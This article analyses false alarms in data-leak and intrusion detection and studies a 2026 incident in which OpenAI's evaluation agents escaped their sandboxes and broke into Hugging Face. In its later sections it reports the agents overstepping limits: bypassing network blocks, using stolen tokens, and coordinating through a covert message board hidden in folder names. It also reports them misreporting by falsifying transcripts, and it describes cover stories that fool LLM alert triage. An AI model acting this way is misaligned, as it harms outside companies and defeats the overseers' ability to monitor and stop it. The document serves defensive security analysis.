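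Suppose a company's developers and agents make N pushes a day, and a share p of them are leaks. A detector with recall r flags rpN leaks. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − p)N harmless pushes. Precision is the real alarms divided by all the alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If five of 50,000 daily pushes are leaks, a detector with 90% recall flags 4.5 leaks a day on average. The table shows how many false alarms it also raises, and what happens if pushes double while leaks stay at five.

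| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | False alarms if pushes double | Precision if pushes double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 8.3% | 100 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 47% | 10 | 31% |

Better recall hardly helps. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that caught every leak would still have a precision of only 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to computer break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every trace could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. Axelsson expected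 that nobody would respond to alarms if 100 a day were false and two were real. He also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on what counts as a leak. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code's help. At that base rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 75%. If a company instead looks for private code sent to a stranger's repository, and this happens once a week, even a 0.01% false-positive rate gives 35 false alarms a week and a precision of 2.5%.

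The false-positive rate also has to be measured per push. If a scanner wrongly flags one line in 100,000 and an average push contains 200 lines, it will flag about 0.2% of harmless pushes, or 100 a day out of 50,000.

### More pushes from agents

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times. The researchers didn't count pushes, but commits per pull request stayed about the same, so pushes probably rose at a similar rate. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

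If Acme's pushes rose by a factor of 3.1, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 1,550 false alarms a day instead of 500. Leaks might rise too, because GitGuardian found a higher leak rate in commits made with Claude Code. More leaks would improve precision, but analysts would still have to read the extra false alarms.

People at the company also had less time to spot a leak themselves. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

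### What surveys and studies report

In two surveys of DLP users, about half of alerts were false. The 300 security leaders in Cyberhaven's *The DLP Disconnect* (2025) put the average at 51%. Cyberhaven sells DLP software and used its survey to criticize older products. The report doesn't define a false positive, but Cyberhaven's later definition (2026) includes any legitimate, authorized action that the software flags as a violation.

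MIND, another DLP vendor, sponsored a survey of 100 senior security and IT leaders by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group. MIND's *Alerts and false positives* puts the share of false positives at 47% and gives no definition alongside the figure. In its press release about the same survey, MIND refers to "a majority of alerts", although 47% is less than half.

A precision of around 50% is far better than the 0.9% in the worked example. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would reach it only if about one event in 95 were a real violation, roughly a hundred times the leak rate in the example. That rate may be realistic for breaches of company policy, such as emailing a customer list to a personal account.

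The newest survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), covers 433 IT and security professionals. Its sponsor, Jazz Security, sells DLP software. The public summary gives no false-positive rate, but it cites false positives and business pressure as limits on how strictly companies enforce their rules. Among respondents whose organizations had lost data, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Only 29% of all respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools, so false-alarm estimates from the rest may be little more than impressions.

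Research on security analysts often mentions a much higher figure, 99%. *CORTEX* (2025), for example, presents it as a finding of empirical studies. The figure comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which reports interviews with 21 people at seven security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that monitor organizations' alarms. It was one lead analyst's description of their own team's alarms, not a measurement. In the researchers' separate survey of 20 practitioners, one said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

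The interviewees also distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", one interviewee's term for correct matches on activity that the organization permits. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java keeps firing at companies that have chosen to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% false alarms were benign triggers.

Coding agents are likely to set off many alarms through harmless activity. If Acme publishes its billing project as open source, for example, even a perfectly accurate fingerprint detector will raise an alarm.

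Canale recently counted false alarms in a simulated company, where 200 employees and their systems produced about 415,000 events a day. Simple rules that checked each event alone found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, or about one for every 89 events. That is close to the 1% rate in the worked example.

### What false alarms cost

At a 1% false-positive rate, the example produces about 505 alarms a day. An analyst with time to check only 50 of them, chosen at random, would find an average of 0.45 of the day's five leaks, or 9%, even though the detector flags 90% of leaks.

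Analysts also make mistakes with the alarms they do read. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, and Alahmadi and colleagues write that checking alarms by hand under this pressure leads to errors, fatigue and burnout.

Companies sometimes ignore correct alarms. In 2013, attackers stole customers' payment card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a $1.6 million detection system had spotted the attackers' software. Target's analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues write that false alarms make most security operations centers (SOCs) reluctant to allow such automatic actions. OpenAI also let a run continue after an alert in the Hugging Face incident, described in the next section.

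Other companies reduce false alarms by inspecting less. In Cyberhaven's survey, 44% said they had disabled inspection of archive files, and 42% of large files. Package uploads are usually compressed archives and model weights are large files, so both exceptions would make an agent's leak harder to notice. Between 32% and 39% had switched off DLP for the finance, HR or marketing department.

Strict rules also interrupt legitimate work. In the same survey, 63% of respondents said overzealous DLP stopped employees from doing their jobs, and 60% said employees were always trying to bypass it. Agents can also try to bypass obstacles, as they did in the screenshot leak.

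### Combining detectors

Acme could require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. Suppose each has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of leaks and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless pushes. False alarms would fall from 500 to 5 a day, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%.

In practice, detectors often raise false alarms on the same pushes. For example, when a team moves a project to a new repository, the first push is unusually large, goes to an unfamiliar destination and contains private code, so detectors for size, destination and content would all flag it. If 20% of the harmless pushes flagged by one detector were also flagged by a second, a system that required both flags would raise 100 false alarms a day, and its precision would be only 4%.

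Detectors can also miss the same leaks. In Apiiro's test, two secret scanners both missed 215 of 1,122 leaked settings files. Acme could raise an alarm when either detector flags a push, but this would roughly double the false alarms and add little recall if both detectors tended to miss the same leaks.

Canale compared several ways of combining alarms on the same simulated data:

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day |
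|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that check one event at a time | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Tuned rules that combine events | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Simple fusion of weak signals | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Fusion that discounts frequent signals | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| The same, fed by tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Tuned fusion across linked people and systems | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The last method passes part of a signal's weight to connected people, machines and accounts. For example, an odd file read on a laptop would make a later push with the laptop owner's login more suspicious. Among attacks that left traces in several kinds of system, this raised the share found from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day.

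Tuning means learning which rules fire on whom during normal activity and suppressing those alarms. It greatly reduced false alarms, but it also cut recall by two thirds on attack types that Canale added after tuning the rules. Canale also gave the simulated company complete logs and identity records, so results at a real company would likely be worse.

### Reading the most serious alarms first

If analysts can handle ten false alarms a day, they should start with the alarms most likely to be real. A severity label assigned in advance is a poor guide when the same label appears on thousands of alarms. Canale's better methods also reduce a signal's weight according to how often its rule fires:

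w = s / (1 + n/10)

Here s is the signal's original score and n is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times. This weighting raised the share of attacks found with at most ten false alarms a day from 10% to 49%.

The weighting makes a leak that looks like everyday activity harder to detect. A rule that flags private code in a push might fire thousands of times a day at Acme, so its signal would get almost no weight even when the code went to an outsider.

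Ranking also becomes less effective as a company grows. In Canale's simulation, making the company ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within the same limit. Running the detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so computing power was not the constraint.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes another approach, waiting-time policies, which delay the response because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting may suit cases where an intruder's behavior becomes clearer over time, but it is less suitable for leaks, since a single push can complete one.

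### Asking the developer

The developer who gave an agent its task often knows whether a push was allowed. If Acme has 1,000 developers and sends them the 500 daily false alarms as questions, each will get one about every two days.

SOC analysts already ask such questions, but they can't always get a ready answer. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that customers sometimes don't know about a change to their own systems until someone asks. In one SOC, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, which sat next to them, had not heard of the tool either.

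Developers may also start approving requests out of habit. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but they had twice as much to read. A request that names the destination and who can see it would probably get more attention than a general request to allow git push.

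Even a well-written question fails if the developer answering it is the one stealing the code. Waiting for an answer also stalls an agent that runs overnight, unless the company lets the push through and asks afterwards.

### Triage by language models

A company can have a language model investigate each alarm and close those that appear harmless. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners said that as they delegate more to such models, their worries shift from false alarms to attacks that people miss because they trust the model too much.

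Canale's results support that concern. The model received each alarm, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and machines involved. It could close the alarm if it was at least 70% confident that the activity was harmless. It closed 90% of false alarms but also 31–44% of the attacks it was given. In the worked example with a 1% false-positive rate, this would leave 50 false alarms a day and raise precision from 0.9% to 5–6%, but reduce recall from 90% to 50–62%.

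The model dismissed more attacks when the attacker had written a cover story into one of the fields it read. A hijacked coding agent writes its own commit messages and pull request descriptions, so a model that triages its pushes should not rely on them. After reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, a small model dismissed 43–86% of alarms about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36% before.

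Canale got better results by limiting which alarms the model could close. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it was at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4, the full system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day across three simulations. The model closed none of the 25 attacks it handled, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. In three new simulations, it closed four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

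Tests with a high proportion of real attacks can make triage look easier than it is. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 98% accurate on 50 real and 50 false alerts. On a second set, it caught four of five real alerts. It correctly rejected all 80 false alerts across the two sets, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag as real 22 of the 500 daily false alarms in the example.

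*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to search for their own evidence. Five common designs were given 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them from attacks. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When a search returned no records, the models often treated this as a reason to close the alert, although a different search might have found evidence.

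Asking a model to check its own work usually made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The reviewing model had the same evidence and its own earlier reasoning, so its review was far from independent.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA that separates these roles. One agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges the dispute and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its published scores imply that it wrongly sent analysts about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same error rates, AIDA would reduce the 500 false alarms a day in the worked example to about six, with a precision of around 42%.

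The test was easier than that comparison suggests. Two rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The attack alerts came from scanning and attempts to gain higher privileges, not from data leaving the network. An agent's push that leaks data and its ordinary pushes could all trigger the same rule, so AIDA would have to use the surrounding evidence to tell them apart.

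## Which alarms sounded in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face, and copied private data and code. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. The data transfers triggered none of these alerts, and the one that led OpenAI to the cause came six days after the break-in ended.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates and many exact times, all in UTC. Most of the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Although this was not ordinary development work, the agents moved data through a package server and public web services that coding agents also use.

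### Notes on the package server

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran internally as a mirror of public registries. They logged in with shared credentials. On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file its task required, so it saved a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents discovered such notes the next day and began leaving their own.

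OpenAI had given the agents access to the server, so they didn't need an exploit to write the notes. Each note was a small file written with a valid login. Shared credentials would have made it hard to build a baseline for each agent. A secret scanner would have found nothing in a request for a missing file.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. The same day, other agents used OpenAI's controlled web gateway to write to Hugging Face with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They saved a file in a repository under one of those users' accounts. This was the earliest confirmed write to an outside platform. As in the Acme example, the agents could reach the service through an approved route, but the account belonged to a stranger. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert for this activity, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting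 it to the July break-in.

Around the same time, an OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed this activity. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert still didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

### The port sweep on June 27

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many connections across a network to see which services respond. This kind of monitoring looks for intruders exploring a system, so it can't detect an agent that leaves a note on a server it already uses.

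The alert nevertheless led responders to trace the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems, so the staff may have seen the sweep as permitted activity that had correctly set off an alarm. Analysts often dismiss such alarms. But the responders had also found a message board that connected agents meant to work separately, and the test did not call for one.

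### The outage on July 4

Agents used the server so heavily over the following week that it stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. The outage was the immediate cause of the alert, so a smaller or quieter group of agents might not have triggered it.

While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken control. They took the server offline, removed the shared credentials from new jobs, blocked the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

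These repairs closed the route the agents had used to take control, but agents could still leave messages for each other. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent used it to reach a public bug-tracking site. If OpenAI had used a firewall outside the server to limit its outgoing connections to package registries, that request should have failed.

By that afternoon, agents had started a new message board, using folder names as messages. A scanner that checked only file contents would have missed these messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organization METR with a Redwood Research staff member, found that agents could post with only the permissions needed to install packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, and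 roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's timeline shows no alert between July 8, when the agents returned to the internet, and July 19. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got around them through the package server. The blocked attempt could have been an early warning, but OpenAI doesn't mention an alert for it.

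On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. A secret scanner on the package server might have caught this if the agent posted the tokens in a readable form. At 04:38 on July 11, agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed break-ins to four accounts on four public services.

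The agents moved data through several services that developers use for ordinary work:

| Service | Ordinary use | What the agents sent through it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Installing software | Notes, credentials, tools and a 731 MB private file |
| Public Hugging Face datasets | Sharing data for AI training and testing | Rows from a private dataset, a 16 MB private archive, and commands and their results |
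| A stranger's account on an artifact-storage service | Storing packages and container images | Responses from other services, credentials and attack files |
| Paste services and webhooks | Sharing text and connecting services | Results from a machine at Modal, a cloud company |
| A web-testing service and a screenshot service | Checking websites | Data from a Hugging Face server, including cloud credentials, returned as an image |

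Content inspection would have had trouble with several of these transfers. An agent encrypted the 16 MB archive and split it into five parts before uploading it, so a fingerprint of the original would not have matched any of them. A text scanner would have missed the credentials in the image.

The traffic would also have been difficult to detect by its destination. A program the agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. Traffic from the company's servers to its own website would not look like a connection to an unfamiliar host. Comparing the traffic with a baseline might have revealed the regular timing, but many legitimate programs also check for updates at fixed intervals.

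Most of the stolen data belonged to Hugging Face. The 731 MB file reached OpenAI's sandboxes as a download through the package server, so an upload limit at OpenAI would not have stopped it. OpenAI also lost at least one secret when agents copied the package server's signing key to an outside site. The key let them forge administrator logins, and it was far too small for an upload limit to catch.

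### The alert on July 19

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls from accounts connected to the package server. Such calls can request new credentials or check an account's permissions. Of the alerts in the incident, this one most resembled a check against a behavioral baseline, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the tool compared the calls with past activity or applied a fixed rule.

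The tool flagged a new round of activity inside OpenAI's own network but did not detect the theft from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the new activity played no part in the earlier break-in. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool's records, which is a particular danger for a company that relies on one tool.

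On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison points out, Hugging Face had already done so because an intruder had used them in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The two companies recognized the connection when they compared their findings.

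| Signal | Date | Time before secrets left Hugging Face on July 11 | Time before the July 19 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the server, with no alert | May 12 | 60 days | 68 days |
| A team observes the message board | Around May 26 | About 46 days | About 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert | June 27 | 14 days | 22 days |
| Outage alert | July 5 | 6 days | 14 days |
| Identity alert | July 19 | 8 days too late | – |

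### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its side before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that collects security records from its servers and uses a language model to separate likely threats from routine noise. The system flagged the attack after connecting several signals, since no single record revealed it. Canale tested similar fusion methods.

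The agents' last action came at 14:14 on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was nearly 58 hours after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that slow paging may have helped delay the response.

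Hugging Face probably had an easier detection problem than OpenAI. Its servers normally process datasets, so a server that starts collecting credentials and exploring other machines stands out. At OpenAI, similar behavior came from agents in a hacking test, where it would stand out less. Hugging Face hasn't published how often its system raises false alarms, so its success in this case doesn't show how well the system would suit another company.

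The volume of activity also made the attack hard to investigate. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that an autonomous system can try every open path faster than people can understand its actions as a whole. Hugging Face's investigators had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. They used language models to reconstruct the timeline in hours, which they say would usually take days. Commercial models refused to analyze the attack commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

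Elastic, which sells detection software, matched the publicly described steps of the attack to its existing rules. It recommends alerting on combinations of actions, such as a program collecting credentials and then contacting an unusual destination, even if the program is an approved agent. This could help when the agents keep switching between public services, since a list of known bad addresses would soon go out of date. But Elastic demonstrated its alert-grouping tool on mock data, which doesn't show whether the rules would have caught the real attack or how many false alarms they would have raised.

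Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, such as repeating commands that have already worked and searching for the names of test questions. These signs might have helped Hugging Face recognize that its attacker was an AI agent. They would be less useful for detecting unauthorized actions by a company's own coding agent, because it also repeats commands in ordinary work.

### Would reading the agents' reasoning have helped?

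OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, along with its actions. Such a monitor can look for an agent that describes doing something it shouldn't, so it doesn't have to recognize the stolen data.

One agent in this incident wrote that using a leaked token against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reasoned that the attack still served its goal. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. A monitor could have treated either kind of message as a warning.

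*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the monitoring system OpenAI had deployed by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors before the incident covered many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations involved.

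The claim rests on a test done after the incident. OpenAI writes that, for its reviews of past runs, it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the types of behavior that had occurred. A monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar incident than on one its developers have just studied.

Neither OpenAI's post nor its technical report gives a false-alarm rate. METR writes that the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert for one in 1,000 would produce 20 false alerts. The false-alarm rate could be higher in a hacking test, where an agent's assigned work requires it to think about breaking into systems.

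OpenAI also ran auto-review, the model that checks some of Codex's approval requests, on records from the incident. In preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the model would have flagged.

Monitors also need reliable records. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, for example by making one command appear in place of another. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read, which is a good reason to keep those logs where an agent can't edit them. A company that buys its agents from someone else may not see the model's full reasoning, because some AI providers return only a summary.

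### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also now expects staff who are paged about the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On June 27, the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is enough to pause a run. If OpenAI had classed the port sweep as severe, the staff would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult once they had found the message board. But a run could still continue after an alert that OpenAI ranked lower.

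The rule should also shorten delays like the one on July 19, although agents can do a lot in half an hour. On July 11, they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, received secrets from its server at 04:38 and posted credentials on their message board by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload. OpenAI's target allows another 30 minutes between the monitor finding a problem and a notification going out, so about an hour could pass before anyone had to pause the run.

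OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. Automatic shutdown would remove most of the delay, but every false alarm would then interrupt research before anyone had checked it, so the missing false-alarm rate matters more for a shutdown than for a page.

### Response, coverage or isolation?

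Accounts of the incident disagree about which failure mattered most. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, emphasizes OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs. OpenAI largely accepts this. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post from the same day it writes "should have" instead of "could have".

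Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes monitoring more, writing that OpenAI's systems were inadequate and failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. The company did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a "classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI had separated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one shared server with network access. On this view, OpenAI should have assumed that agents trained to find security flaws would eventually get out of the sandbox, and should have designed the rest of the system to limit the damage.

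The dates support different explanations for different parts of the incident. Responders knew about the message board and the route through the network by June 27, two weeks before Hugging Face lost any secrets. More monitoring would have added little that they needed to know that day. But from July 8 to July 19, OpenAI's staff had no alert to respond to, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

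Stopping the June run alone would not have been enough. OpenAI started new evaluations in July, and the agents that rebuilt the message board used a model trained while the earlier board was available. A pause would have had to last until OpenAI had stopped agents from communicating through the shared server and examined what the model had learned from using it.

Better isolation would have reduced the need for anyone to interpret an alert correctly. For example, a separate package server for each agent would have removed the shared message board. Separate servers might not have kept every agent inside, because the agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. But an agent that escaped would have had a harder time sharing its methods and stolen credentials with hundreds of others. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. Most software companies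 can't do the same because their coding agents have to install packages.
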